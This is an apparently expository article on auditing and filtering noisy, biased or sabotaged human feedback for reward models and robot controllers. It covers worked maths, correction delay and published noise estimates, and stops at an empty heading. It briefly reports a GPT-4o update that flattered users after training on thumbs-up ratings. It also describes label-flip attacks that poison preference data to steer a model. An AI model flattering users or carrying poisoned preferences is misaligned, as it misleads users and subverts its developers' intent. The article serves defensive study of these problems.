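# Filtering Noisy and Harmful Human Feedback for Reward Models and Controllers

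## What human feedback teaches, and what makes it noisy or harmful

In machine learning, human feedback is information that people give a system about its behaviour, such as which of two answers they liked better, where they pushed a robot's arm, or when they grabbed the steering wheel. Developers rely on it where nobody can write the goal down as a rule. No formula defines a helpful answer or the distance at which a diner feels at ease with a robot waiter, but most people can recognise a bad answer or an uncomfortable distance. The best-known technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a program first estimates what people want from their reactions, then learns by trial and error to behave in ways that score well on that estimate. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng et al., 2023) traces the idea to two papers from 2011 and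 lists uses in language models, image generation, games and robotics.

People also misread, tire, react late and sometimes lie, and models trained on their feedback learn the resulting errors too. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 result by Gao, Alon and Metzler in which a 10% increase in wrongly recorded preferences could lower a language model's win rate in comparisons by 30%.

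### Labels, corrections and takeovers

A feedback item is one unit of human input for training. The simplest kind is the preference label, which records that a person judged one of two outputs or behaviours better than the other. For example, a person produces a preference label when they ask a chat assistant a question, get two answers side by side and click on the one they prefer.

A correction is a physical or control input that a person uses to change what a machine is doing. In one example from *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, 2017), a robot arm carries a coffee mug from cabinet to table too high for comfort, so the person beside it pushes the arm down. Robots had traditionally treated such a push as a disturbance and gone back to their plan once the person let go, but Bajcsy and colleagues treat it as evidence that the plan was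 wrong.

In a takeover, a person temporarily takes control from the machine. *Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses takeovers from production cars in three Chinese cities. In one, the car left too little room for a sanitation worker entering its path, and the driver had to steer around him. For each takeover, the car stores the 30 seconds before the driver stepped in and the 30 seconds after. The driver's steering shows what to do, and the takeover itself suggests that something was going wrong beforehand. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, separates protective withdrawals, where the person only gets the machine out of trouble, from demonstrations of how to recover and finish the task. A robot that copied withdrawals as if they were demonstrations of the task would learn to back off.

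### How labels train a reward model

No one can label every output that a system will ever produce. Developers therefore use the labels they have to fit a reward model, a learned function that scores outputs or behaviour as the people who gave the feedback would. The usual recipe rests on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

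Here r(A) and r(B) are the unobserved rewards of the two outputs, and P is the probability that a person prefers A. P is 0.50 when the rewards are equal, 0.73 when r(A) is higher by 1, and 0.90 when it is higher by 2.20. The inverse formula, ln(P/(1 − P)), converts an observed preference rate into a reward gap. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the observed choices as a noisy reflection of underlying strengths.

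Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded labels as probable as possible under the formula. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that this is logistic regression on reward differences. Only the differences between scores matter, so the zero level is arbitrary for each prompt, and any score far from the labelled examples is an extrapolation. Reinforcement learning then trains the system to produce outputs with high scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular shortcut, trains the language model on the labels without a separate reward model. It uses the same formula, so bad labels cause harm there too.

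The formula allows for honest disagreement, since a preference of 0.90 means that one judgment in ten goes the other way with nobody at fault. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses that preference labels, unlike answers to sums, are not ground truth; people give them under instructions, time pressure and ambiguity, and two reasonable raters may differ. So a label can be wrong only relative to a reference, such as an expert's verdict, a written policy or the rater's own considered view. The noise rate, the share of feedback items that are wrong, means little until someone names that reference.

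### How corrections change a controller

A controller is the rule or program that turns a machine's current state into its next action. Model predictive control (MPC) is a useful example because its parts are easy to see. At each moment the controller looks a short way ahead, T steps, and searches for the actions u that solve

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{T-1}} \; \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} c(x_t,u_t) + h(x_T) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_{t+1} = f(x_t,u_t), \quad g_\theta(x,u) \le 0$$

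The cost c penalises bad states and wasted effort along the way, h penalises ending in the wrong place, f predicts how the machine will move, and g is a safety constraint that the whole plan must satisfy. The controller carries out only the first action, checks where the machine is, and plans again.

A correction can change the cost or the constraint. Bajcsy and colleagues, whose robot plans by a related method, change the objective. They describe a path by features, such as its total height above the table, and give each feature a weight θ in the robot's reward. From the push they work out the path that the person seems to have wanted, and then shift the weights:

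$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \alpha\,\big(\Phi(\text{wanted path}) - \Phi(\text{planned path})\big)$$

Suppose the planned path has a height total of 10, the wanted path 7, and the step size α is 0.1. The weight on height falls by 0.3, and the robot replans the rest of the movement lower down. In a user study with three tasks, people spent less time and effort on a robot that learned this way than on one that returned to its old plan. The researchers had chosen the right behaviour and shown it to the participants beforehand, so each push had a known correct answer. In a kitchen there is no known correct answer, and the rule shifts the same weights in the same way if the push was an accidental knock with an elbow.

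Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) take the other route, changing the constraint, in *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback*. They use the direction of a correction, such as "left" or "right" on a steering wheel, but not its strength. Each correction rules out the versions of the constraint that do not fit it, and the robot continues with those that remain. This works if people's corrections point towards safety, which Xie and colleagues present as an empirical observation about how people tend to behave. If someone signals "left" when they mean "right", the correction could rule out the constraint they had in mind.

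### Four faults

Random error is the most familiar fault. A distracted rater clicks on the wrong answer, and the result is a flip, a preference label recorded the wrong way round. Some ratings are close to random because there was no opinion behind them. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found one person who had rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a polite greeting in return, at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. They examined 44 cases in which an annotator had scored an identical exchange at least 15 points apart, and put 25 of them down to the absence of any real preference. (These were scores for single answers; a forced choice between two answers may well be easier to make consistently.)

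Often, though, the chance of error depends on the item. Much of the earlier work on noisy labels assumed one fixed flip rate for the whole dataset, which Xu and colleagues argue is unrealistic. Their model predicts the flip rate from the length of the answers, how improbable their wording is, and how close their rewards are. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) likewise says disagreement is more likely on complex or ambiguous prompts. Human takeovers are also less reliable at some moments than others. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) watched eight people supervise a simulated robot. Participants tended to step in after progress had stalled for a while, rather than at the single bad action, and they then often acted worse than a well-trained policy would have in the same place. The study was small, but the delay is consistent with *Improving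 Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026), which notes that human reaction time leaves undesirable states inside the recorded intervention.

Systematic error is worse than random error because the people making it agree with one another. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift. Ghafouri and colleagues report a bias in safety ratings. Annotators who were inconsistent on similar prompts rated content about 13 points less harmful, on a 100-point scale, than consistent annotators did. Part of this gap could arise because a rater who scores nearly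 everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, but the gap is hard to explain by errors that scatter evenly around a common mean. A reward model cannot recognise a systematic error as a mistake. In experiments in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), three out of every four responses to a question carried a cognitive bias, and reward models with standard training learned to predict the biased answers. On one of the two question sets, they matched the correct answer less than 2% of the time.

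Unlike all of these, deliberate sabotage involves someone choosing which items to corrupt. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, imagine annotators for a content-moderation system who mark hate speech as desirable. The number of false labels an attacker needs depends on the method. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites a proof by Nika and colleagues that an attacker who injects false preference data may need a lot of it to mislead the training. It also cites a newer attack that flips a small, carefully picked subset of existing labels to steer the model towards a target of the attacker's choice, so a low noise rate doesn't prove that the feedback is safe.

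### Too bold, too cautious

For machines that act in the world, the most important bias in human feedback is the one between progress and safety. This bias can only be judged once someone has stated the intended balance between the two. Feedback is over-aggressive if it pushes the system to take more risk than that balance allows, and over-conservative if it pushes the system to be more cautious than the balance requires.

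Xie and colleagues mention a robot that serves food in a crowded restaurant. Some diners are comfortable with it a foot or two away, while others want it farther off. Suppose the owner decides that the robot should reach every table within a minute and stay half a metre from seated guests. A guest who pushes it two metres away is then giving over-conservative feedback, even if the guest is sincere, though the same push would be correct if the owner required two metres. A hurried waiter who forces the robot through a 20-centimetre gap is giving over-aggressive feedback.

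Bukharin and colleagues give an example of over-aggressive labelling, in which an untrained annotator prefers the household robot that finishes quickly and overlooks the property it might have damaged. Ren and colleagues' driving logs contain both over-cautious and over-aggressive feedback. Some drivers take over although the car's plan was reasonable, and a car that copies them learns to avoid sound manoeuvres. Others intend to be cautious but step in after the correction should have begun. Their feedback is over-aggressive in effect, because a car that copies them learns to react late.

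Somebody has to choose the balance, and feedback alone cannot determine it, because averaging what people want is also a choice. In Xie and colleagues' controller, part of this choice is the weight of a penalty that grows as a plan approaches the safety limit. A larger weight makes the robot more cautious. OpenAI similarly explains that the set of reward signals and their relative weights shape a language model's behaviour at the end of training.

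### One noise rate, two outcomes

A simple calculation shows how random error differs from systematic bias. Suppose careful raters would prefer a cautious behaviour to a bold one with probability 0.90, and 20% of the labels are then flipped at random. Xu and colleagues show that with a true preference p and a flip rate ε, the observed preference rate is (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p). Here that is 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.74, which shrinks the reward gap under the Bradley-Terry formula from 2.20 to 1.05. If the raters had no preference, the observed rate would still be 0.50, so the random flips would not create one.

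Suppose instead that 20% of labels favour the cautious option whatever the rater saw. When the two options are tied, the cautious one now receives 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 = 0.60 of the labels, and the reward model learns a gap of 0.41 that does not exist.

| True preference for the cautious option (reward gap) | After 20% random flips | When 20% of labels always favour caution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 (2.20) | 0.74 (1.05) | 0.92 (2.44) |
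| 0.50 (0) | 0.50 (0) | 0.60 (0.41) |
| 0.40 (−0.41) | 0.44 (−0.24) | 0.52 (0.08) |
| 0.10 (−2.20) | 0.26 (−1.05) | 0.28 (−0.94) |

The row for 0.40 deserves attention. Raters slightly prefer the bold option there, random flips weaken that preference, and the lean reverses it.

More data averages out random error. With 100 labels on a tied pair, chance alone moves the observed share by about five percentage points; with 10,000 labels, it moves the share by about half a point. The gaps between scores stay compressed, but the better option keeps the higher score. More data does not correct the lean, so the estimate settles on 0.60 and becomes more precise but remains wrong.

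The same 20% overall flip rate can occur when error depends on the item. If four fifths of the items have a flip rate of 10% and the hardest fifth have a rate of 60%, the overall rate is still 20%. On the hard items, where people most needed help, a true preference of 0.90 appears as 0.42, so the reward model learns the wrong order.

This suggests an order of work for anyone deciding which feedback to learn from. The first step is to measure the noise and identify which faults produced it, because the overall noise rate is of little use alone. The second is to score each item for how likely it is to be wrong or to push beyond the chosen balance. The third is to discard, correct or down-weight items based on their scores. A procedure that decides, before or during training, which feedback items to use is called a filter. The last step is to test whether the trained system improved, using a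 reference that does not share the feedback's bias. OpenAI did run a trial of the flattering GPT-4o before releasing it, but the trial relied on signals from users, who liked the model.

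## How physical corrections differ from preference labels on text

Filtering a chat assistant's preference labels and filtering pushes on a robot arm can follow the same steps in the same order, but the data are very different. A label is a single bit, A or B, while a push produces a series of sensor readings. A force sensor that reads three axes 100 times a second records 150 numbers during a half-second push, in addition to the arm's position and speed at each reading. The extra detail gives a filter more to check but also introduces kinds of error that a label cannot have.

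| Property | Preference label on text | Physical correction |
|---|---|---|
| Record | One bit | Force, direction, timing and duration, plus the machine's state |
| Usual error model | A flip, with some probability | Sensor noise, tremor, delay and overshoot |
| Independence | A fair approximation when different people label different pairs | Poor, because each push changes the situation that the next one responds to |
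| Repetition | The same pair can go back to the same rater, or to ten others | The moment never returns; the robot can at most rerun its plan |
| What one item reveals alone | Which output won, but not by how much or why | Roughly where, when and which way to change, but not why |
| Checking one item alone | Usually takes a second opinion or a model | Physics and known limits expose some errors |
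| Deleting one item before training | Removes its whole effect | Leaves the machine where the push put it |

### Checking a single item

A click on answer A doesn't show whether the rater read both answers carefully or clicked by accident. Checking it requires asking another rater, asking the same rater again, or training a model to predict which answer people would normally choose. Ghafouri and colleagues could identify the annotator who scored the same greeting at 10, 50 and 100 only because that exchange had come up several times. Most text can't be tested directly, although code can be run to see whether it passes its tests.

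A push leaves traces that have to agree with one another. Bajcsy and colleagues write the arm's motion as

$$\dot{x} = f(x,\, u_R + u_H)$$

where x is the arm's position and velocity, u_R the torque from its motors and u_H the torque from the person. The robot knows the first torque and measures the motion, so it can estimate the second. Suppose, treating the arm as a simple 4 kg mass, that it accelerates by 0.5 m/s² more than its motors explain. The outside force must then be about 2 newtons, and a sensor reading of 40 newtons points to a fault in the sensor or in the robot's model of itself. A designer can also compare the requested path with facts that hold whatever the person wants: the table is solid, the joints have stops and the motors have a top speed.

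These tests catch false measurements and impossible requests, but none of them catches a bump from someone's elbow that moves the robot's arm 5 cm sideways to a position it can reach.

### Delay and overshoot

Physical corrections arrive late because people need time to react. If a robot's hand moves at 0.5 m/s and the person beside it responds after 0.3 seconds, the correction comes 15 cm past the position that prompted it. A learner that links the push to the position where the robot detected the force will change its behaviour in the wrong place, perhaps beyond the obstacle that worried the person. The same delay matters less on a slower robot, since at 0.1 m/s the gap is only 3 cm.

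Tremor and sensor noise are random and average out, but reaction delay is systematic because it makes every correction late. Shifting every time stamp back by 0.3 seconds helps, but if real delays range from 0.2 to 0.5 seconds, the corrections will still be anywhere from 5 cm too early to 10 cm too late for motion at 0.5 m/s.

The usual mathematical model of a push leaves delay out. In Bajcsy and colleagues' version,

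$$P(u_H \mid x, u_R; \theta) \propto e^{Q(x,\, u_R+u_H;\, \theta)}$$

where Q is the total reward to expect if the arm moves this way now and behaves optimally afterwards. Like the Bradley-Terry formula, this makes better choices exponentially more likely without ruling out bad ones. But x is the state at the moment of the push, and the person was reacting to an earlier one.

Delay matters at the end of a push too. If someone guides the arm sideways at 0.2 m/s and lets go 0.3 seconds after it reaches the right spot, they move it 6 cm too far and will probably push it back. The second push then corrects the first. Many learning methods ignore this connection and multiply the probabilities of the separate corrections, which treats them as independent given the person's goal. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) rejects that assumption and proposes a way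 to evaluate the whole sequence together.

A late correction may also begin with recovery moves, because the operator first has to get the robot out of trouble. In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave operators a headset that drew the robot's next 1.5 seconds of planned motion in the room, so that they could step in before an error. Robots trained on these early corrections made roughly a tenth as many unnecessary recovery moves as robots trained on late ones.

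### Why direction is more reliable than size

Suppose the arm is 10 cm from where the person wants it, and the person's dissatisfaction grows with the square of that distance. A push in the right direction helps if it moves the arm less than 20 cm. When the arm is 1 cm away, the limit is 2 cm. A push in the right direction that overshoots by 6 cm therefore helps at the start of teaching, when it leaves the arm 6 cm off instead of 10, but does harm near the end, when it leaves the arm 6 cm off instead of 1.

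Jin, Murphey and colleagues, in *Learning From Human Directional Corrections* (2022), make this argument in general form. Methods that use the size of a correction need the corrected motion to cost less than the original, and the range of pushes that satisfy this shrinks as the robot improves. If a method uses only the direction, the correction a has to satisfy just

$$\langle -\nabla J,\, a \rangle > 0$$

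where J is the cost that the person has in mind. The push must point somewhere downhill, and half of all possible pushes do, however close the robot is to the goal. The test is lenient for the same reason, since a random knock has an even chance of passing it.

The force of a correction also depends on the robot. Many robots that work near people use impedance control, which makes the arm resist like a spring. Moving the arm 3 cm takes 3 newtons at a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre and 15 newtons at 500, so the same intended correction can produce different force readings. *Learning the Correct Robot Trajectory in Real-Time from Physical Human Interactions* (Losey and O'Malley, 2019) models the push as a weighted sum of position error and velocity error. Under that model, a hard push can mean that the arm is far from its proper path or moving at the wrong speed.

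### Spreading one push over a whole path

A half-second push touches a small part of a ten-second movement, and the learner has to guess what the person wants for the rest. Under plain impedance control, the robot makes no guess and returns to its old path. Losey and O'Malley (2017), in *Trajectory Deformations from Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, instead let the force bend the path that the robot intends to follow next, which reduced people's effort and improved the movement. Bajcsy and colleagues obtain the "wanted path" in their weight update in a similar way:

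$$\xi_{\text{wanted}} = \xi_{\text{planned}} + \mu A^{-1} U$$

U is zero except at the moment of the push, μ sets the size of the change, and the matrix A determines how the change spreads. If A penalises acceleration, the path bends smoothly. For example, on a path with five waypoints between a fixed start and finish, with the arm at rest at both ends, a push that shifts the middle waypoint by 10 cm under a standard acceleration penalty also shifts its neighbours by 7.7 cm and the outer two by 3.5 cm. The person moved only the middle waypoint, and the other four shifts come from the designer's choice of A, so an accidental knock puts all five waypoints in the wrong place.

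Jin and colleagues object that this step adds settings to tune and can distort what the robot learns. The designer must also choose how far a push should spread. In Losey and O'Malley's 2019 method, a push changes only the nearby waypoints if the path is described by waypoints, but changes the whole path if it is described by features such as height. The method coped well with people who pushed in unexpected ways, but with the wrong kind of description it eventually did worse than robots that did not learn at all.

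### Turning corrections into preferences

A physical correction can be rewritten as a preference label that ranks the corrected path above the original, so that the many existing tools for such labels can be used. Mehta and Losey's *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* does this to train a single reward model on all three kinds of input. When a person ranks two paths, the model learns only that the preferred path should score higher than the other. From a correction, it learns that the corrected segment should score higher than both the segment it replaced and small random variations of itself.

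A preference label can't support the second claim, which holds only if the push ended in the right place. If the person overshot by 6 cm, the reward model learns to score that position higher than one that overshoots by only 3 cm.

The approach nonetheless worked in a study with 15 people, five for each of three tasks. After six inputs per method, it brought the robot's path closer to the ideal than two of the three rival methods did on every task, and closer than all three did on one task. The participants gave a mix of demonstrations, corrections and preferences, so the study does not isolate the value of the corrections.

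In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) measured more directly what the conversion loses, using 876 corrections from 120 people who supervised a robot arm picking up and placing objects. They inferred where the person wanted the object to go in two ways. The first turned each correction into a single comparison between the whole corrected path and the rest of the robot's plan. The second divided both paths into 30 matching moments and compared them moment by moment. The error, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence (where zero is a perfect match), was 0.703 with the single comparison and 0.073 with the 30 comparisons, so most of the useful detail lay in where along the path the two paths differed.

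The timing of a correction provides separate information. Wang and Fitzgerald also built comparisons from the seconds before each correction, assuming that the person had seen the robot's behaviour as getting steadily worse. These comparisons predicted the time left until a correction with an average error of 0.94 seconds, against 1.18 for the moment-by-moment comparisons. Wang and Fitzgerald did not use the learned values to control a robot, so their result shows a gain in interpreting corrections but not yet in robot behaviour. The paper also cautions that a corrected path may only be an acceptable recovery. A correction therefore suggests that the new path is better than what the robot was doing, but not necessarily that it is right.

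Late corrections seem to convert poorly into preference labels. Jiang and colleagues paired the motion that the robot proposed during an intervention with the motion that followed from the same physical state, and trained the robot to favour the second. Across four tasks, success rates were 40–68% with early corrections, 16–48% with late ones, and 0–20% with a mixture of the two. When the robot imitated the corrections instead, the same mixture gave 36–60%, better than either kind alone. Each rate comes from 25 trials, so the values are rough, but the pattern held on all four tasks. One possible explanation is that the preference comparisons contradict each other, since a late correction ranks backing away above going forward and an early one from a similar position may do the reverse. Imitation would avoid this conflict because it doesn't rank the two motions.

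One correction can also yield several preferences. In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) use each moment when a person overrides the robot's action. They predict the states the robot would have reached by repeating its own action, assume the person would have preferred the same override in each of the next L states, and add L preference pairs to the training data. In a driving simulator with a human supervisor, this method reached a 76% success rate after 10,000 steps, compared with 46% for the best competing method. Performance peaked at L = 4, or 0.4 seconds of driving. Over longer stretches, the copied labels became less accurate because the original steering correction no longer suited the later states. Cai and colleagues assume that the supervisor is always right, but at L = 4 a mistaken override produces four wrong labels that agree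 with one another.

### The physical effect remains

Deleting a preference label before training removes its influence completely, but deleting a physical correction removes only its effect on learning, because the person's torque has already moved the robot. If a passer-by knocks the arm 10 cm towards a vase, the arm is still 10 cm closer to the vase even if the filter discards the knock, and everything recorded afterwards starts from that position. Suppose a colleague then pulls the arm away. If the filter drops the knock but keeps the pull, the robot learns to fix a mistake that its own plan never contained.

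### Consequences for filter design

For text, the designer has to plan for checking labels while collecting them, by repeating pairs or using a second group of raters. Otherwise, a filter can only compare a person's label with a model's prediction. The designer of a robot can start with simple checks on sensors and limits, and reserve human review for pushes that are physically plausible but odd. If the task is safe to rerun, the robot can also repeat its plan and collect several corrections before learning from any of them, as Jin and colleagues suggest. A person who has seen the plan before may push earlier the second time, so the repeated corrections are not perfect copies.

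A filter should account for delay before it scores a correction. If it compares a push with the state at the moment of contact, it may reject a sensible correction because the robot has already moved 15 cm past whatever prompted it. Comparing the push with a window of earlier states makes more sense, as does giving more weight to its direction than to its size.

Label filters can often judge items one at a time, but pushes that follow closely on one another should be judged together. In the earlier coffee mug example, suppose the person pushes the height total from 10 down to 6, overshooting the wanted 7, and then nudges it back up to 7. With a step size of 0.1, the two updates change the weight on height by −0.4 and +0.1, which gives the correct total of −0.3. If a filter discards the small second push as noise, the change stays at −0.4. Preference labels copied from the same override should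 also be grouped. The four labels from one override record a single judgment by one person, so a filter that counts their agreement as confirmation will give too much weight to a mistaken override. Storing the raw force and timing with any converted preferences makes it possible to trace them back to the push they came from.

Finally, a physical correction requires two decisions, how to respond and whether to learn from it, while a preference label requires only the second. The controller has to respond to a push at once, usually by yielding, even if the push is a mistake, because a stiff arm can hurt someone. The decision about learning can wait until the movement is over, when the filter can also check whether the person pushed the arm back.

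## Measuring how much of the feedback is wrong

A wrong label looks just like a right one, so an audit has to estimate a dataset's noise rate from a sample. It starts with easier checks that don't need correct answers, then moves on to more laborious ones that do.

### Repeats and second opinions

The audit begins by showing people some comparisons they have already judged, about a week later and with the two answers in swapped positions. The delay makes it harder to repeat a choice from memory, and the swap exposes anyone who always clicks on the left. If someone chooses a different answer the second time, it means a slip, a guess or a near-tie.

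Next, several people label the same items. If two raters each make random errors at rate e, independently of one another, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$a = (1-e)^2 + e^2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad e = \frac{1-\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

Agreement of 70% therefore implies an error rate of about 18%, not 30%, because either rater may be responsible for a disagreement. Agreement of 90% implies 5%, and 60% implies 28%. Agreement of 50% is no better than chance. With 200 shared pairs, a measured agreement of 70% is accurate to within about six points, so the error rate e is between 14% and 24%.

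Raters' error rates usually differ. If two raters have error rates e₁ and e₂ and agree on a fraction a of items, then 2a − 1 = (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂). With three raters, there is one such equation for each pair, which is enough to solve for all three error rates. For example, if Ann and Ben agree on 74% of items, Ann and Cem on 66%, and Ben and Cem on 62%, then Ann errs 10% of the time, Ben 20% and Cem 30%.

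The calculation goes wrong when errors are not random and independent, or when the raters differ for good reasons.

| What two raters do | True error rate | Agreement | Error rate from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Err at random on 20% of items | 20% | 68% | 20% |
| Err 10% of the time on four fifths of the items and 60% on the rest | 20% | 76% | 14% |
| Make the same mistake on one item in five | 20% | 100% | 0% |
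| Make no mistakes, but honestly split 90 to 10 on every item | 0% | 82% | 10% |

Hard items and shared mistakes make the formula underestimate how much of the feedback is wrong, while honest differences of opinion make it overestimate. A real dataset probably contains all three, so the formula doesn't give an upper or lower bound on the error rate.

Having raters judge some items twice helps separate the causes of disagreement. Suppose raters agree with themselves on 90% of repeated items but with each other on only 70%. Careless errors alone would leave agreement between raters at 90% too, so the other 20 points come from raters with different but stable views, perhaps because they read the instructions differently. Clearer instructions might narrow that gap, but removing careless errors won't.

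### Known answers and a clean set

Agreement between annotators can't reveal a mistake they all make, so the auditor then hides items with known answers among the ordinary ones. For *HelpSteer* (2023), a dataset of rated answers, annotators took a training course that ended with a test on 35 sample responses. Such a test is long enough to separate good raters from very poor ones but not much more, since someone who errs 20% of the time will usually get 3 to 11 items wrong. Annotators also take the test before they are tired, which is a reason to keep inserting known items throughout the work.

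Passing such checks shows that workers are paying attention, but not that their judgment is good. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 online workers assessed 900 responses from AI assistants, with attention checks and about five assessments per response. Agreement between each worker and the average of the others was only 0.320, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Items with known answers also tend to be easy, because somebody had to be sure of the answer, so workers probably make fewer errors on them than on the rest.

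The equivalent for a robot is a staged run, in which the auditor programs the arm to carry a cup 10 cm too high, asks people to correct it, and records where they leave the cup. These errors vary in size, so their average and spread are more useful than a single error rate. If people push the cup down by 14 cm on average, with a spread of 2 cm, the extra 4 cm is systematic overshoot and the 2 cm is random error.

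The most expensive step is building the clean set, a small number of feedback items that experts check carefully enough to serve as a reference. The items should be a random sample of the real data, not items picked because they look suspicious, and the experts should not see the original labels, which might sway them. The experts also need a written standard and a way to mark pairs they can't decide. If 80 of 400 original labels are wrong, the noise rate is 20%, give or take 4 points.

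With a clean set, the auditor can test whether the raters' errors favor one kind of answer. Suppose the cautious option is correct in 200 of the 400 pairs and the bold option in the other 200. The raters got 25 of the first group wrong (12.5%) and 55 of the second (27.5%). Chance would rarely produce a gap of more than 8 points, so this 15-point gap is good evidence that the raters favor caution. The same comparison works for long and short answers, close and clear pairs, or individual raters. However, 400 pairs are too few to divide into many groups. With 20 groups of 20, each estimated error rate can be off by up to 18 points, and one group is likely to look unusual by chance.

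### Where the published figures come from

Papers on noisy preferences often open with alarming numbers. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, write that Anthropic and NVIDIA report annotator consistency of only 60–70%, and that noise corrupts 20–40% of open-source preference data. Both claims are less precise than the sources they cite.

The Anthropic figure comes from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), which reports average agreement of about 63% between the company's researchers and its crowdworkers, not among the crowdworkers themselves. Estimating the crowdworkers' error rate from this figure requires an assumption about how often the researchers erred. The crowdworkers were wrong 37% of the time if the researchers never erred, 34% if the researchers erred 10% of the time, and about 25% if the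 two groups were equally unreliable. Anthropic had not screened its workers for label quality. It had judged the most prolific ones mainly by how sophisticated and varied their conversations with the AI were.

The NVIDIA figure probably comes from *HelpSteer2* (2024), which reports a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.706 for helpfulness. Weighted kappa is not a percentage; it measures agreement beyond chance and counts large gaps between two scores more heavily than small ones. For a choice between two equally common options, an unweighted kappa of 0.706 would mean 85% agreement. Kappa was 0.465 before the team cleaned the data by removing annotators it did not trust and keeping the three ratings that agreed best out of up to five per item. Selecting ratings that agree raises agreement even if they are no more accurate than the rest.

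*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) compiled the 20–40% range from earlier work. Most entries in its table cover preferences from AI systems or reward models, not people. The only range for human labels, 19–37%, comes from a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues that used MT-Bench, a set of questions for testing chat assistants. If that range measures disagreement with a perfect expert, it is an error rate. If it measures disagreement between two equally fallible people, the formula gives an error rate of 11–25%.

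*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* estimates that 38.97% of HH-RLHF, the public dataset from Anthropic's study, is noisy. The estimate comes from Cleanlab, a program that flags labels to which a trained model assigns low probability. It flagged 125,334 of 321,600 samples, which the paper says only "potentially" contain noise. HH-RLHF has about 161,000 training pairs, so the samples may be single answers rather than pairs. If Cleanlab judged each answer separately, it had no information about the answer that the rater compared it with, and a good answer that lost to a better one would look like a labelling mistake.

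That would also explain the contrast with the other datasets in the same comparison. SHP, another collection of human choices, was at 47.77%, close to chance, while three datasets that score answers individually were between 1.44% and 6.09%. The low figures don't prove that the labels are good either. GPT-4 labeled one of the three, UltraFeedback, and a consistent model's labels are easy to predict whether or not they are right.

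A label that contradicts a reward model may well be correct. Suppose 10% of labels are wrong, and a reward model picks the better answer 70% of the time, whether or not the label is right. Out of 100 items, the model and label would then disagree on about 34, and the label would be right on 27 of those. Treating every disagreement as a labeling error would therefore be wrong about four times in five. An accuracy near 70% is realistic, since the standard reward model that Zhang and colleagues trained on HH-RLHF matched 68% of its test labels. If the model learned from the same raters, it also shares their systematic errors and will not flag them.

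When an AI judge disagrees with human raters, the AI is sometimes right. In *HumanAgencyBench*, the AI judge matched the average human score better (0.583) than individual workers matched one another. The researchers had to read through the disagreements to find out which side was right, and they tended to agree with the AI.

### What random noise does to training

Gao and colleagues also measured how much wrong preferences harm training. They had a small language model write pairs of answers, treated a large reward model's preferences between them as correct, and corrupted those preferences at rates from 5% to 50%. Then they trained the small model on the corrupted preferences with DPO and counted how often the reward model preferred the small model's new answers to its old ones.

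Below 30% noise, adding ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20–30 points, and the often-quoted warning that it can cause a 30-point drop applies only in this range. Training still helped at 45% noise but did harm at 50%, where the labels carry no information.

The earlier formula for random flips explains the shape of the curve once it is rearranged to show how far the observed preference rate lies from one half:

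$$p_{\text{obs}} - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2\varepsilon)\left(p-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

At a noise rate of ε, a developer needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels to detect the smaller lean with the same confidence. That is 2.8 times as many at 20% noise, 6 times at 30%, 25 times at 40% and 100 times at 45%.

Later results show that the damage also depends on the data. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on three datasets with extra random flips and tested them all on RewardBench, a common set of comparisons for evaluating reward models. The entries are percentages of correct choices.

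| Training data | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward | 83.9 | 69.4 | 60.6 |
| UltraFeedback | 71.8 | 70.2 | 66.5 |
| HH-RLHF | 66.5 | 65.8 | 64.4 |

Skywork-Reward, a carefully selected dataset, lost 23 points, while HH-RLHF lost only 2. Perhaps HH-RLHF lost less because more of its labels were wrong to start with. Random flips also correct some of the wrong labels, so if a fifth are already wrong, flipping a random 20% of all labels leaves 32% wrong rather than 40%. But the datasets also differ in subject matter, so we can't tell from the table how noisy each one was originally.

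Reinforcement learning may be more fragile than DPO, because it searches for outputs with high scores and so finds the reward model's mistakes. Zhang and colleagues ran a simulation in which another reward model stood in for human experts. A language model trained against a clean reward model reached a win rate of 74.3%. When 30% of the labels in the reward model's data were flipped, the win rate was 48.7%, and answer quality declined as training continued.

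### When errors depend on the behaviour

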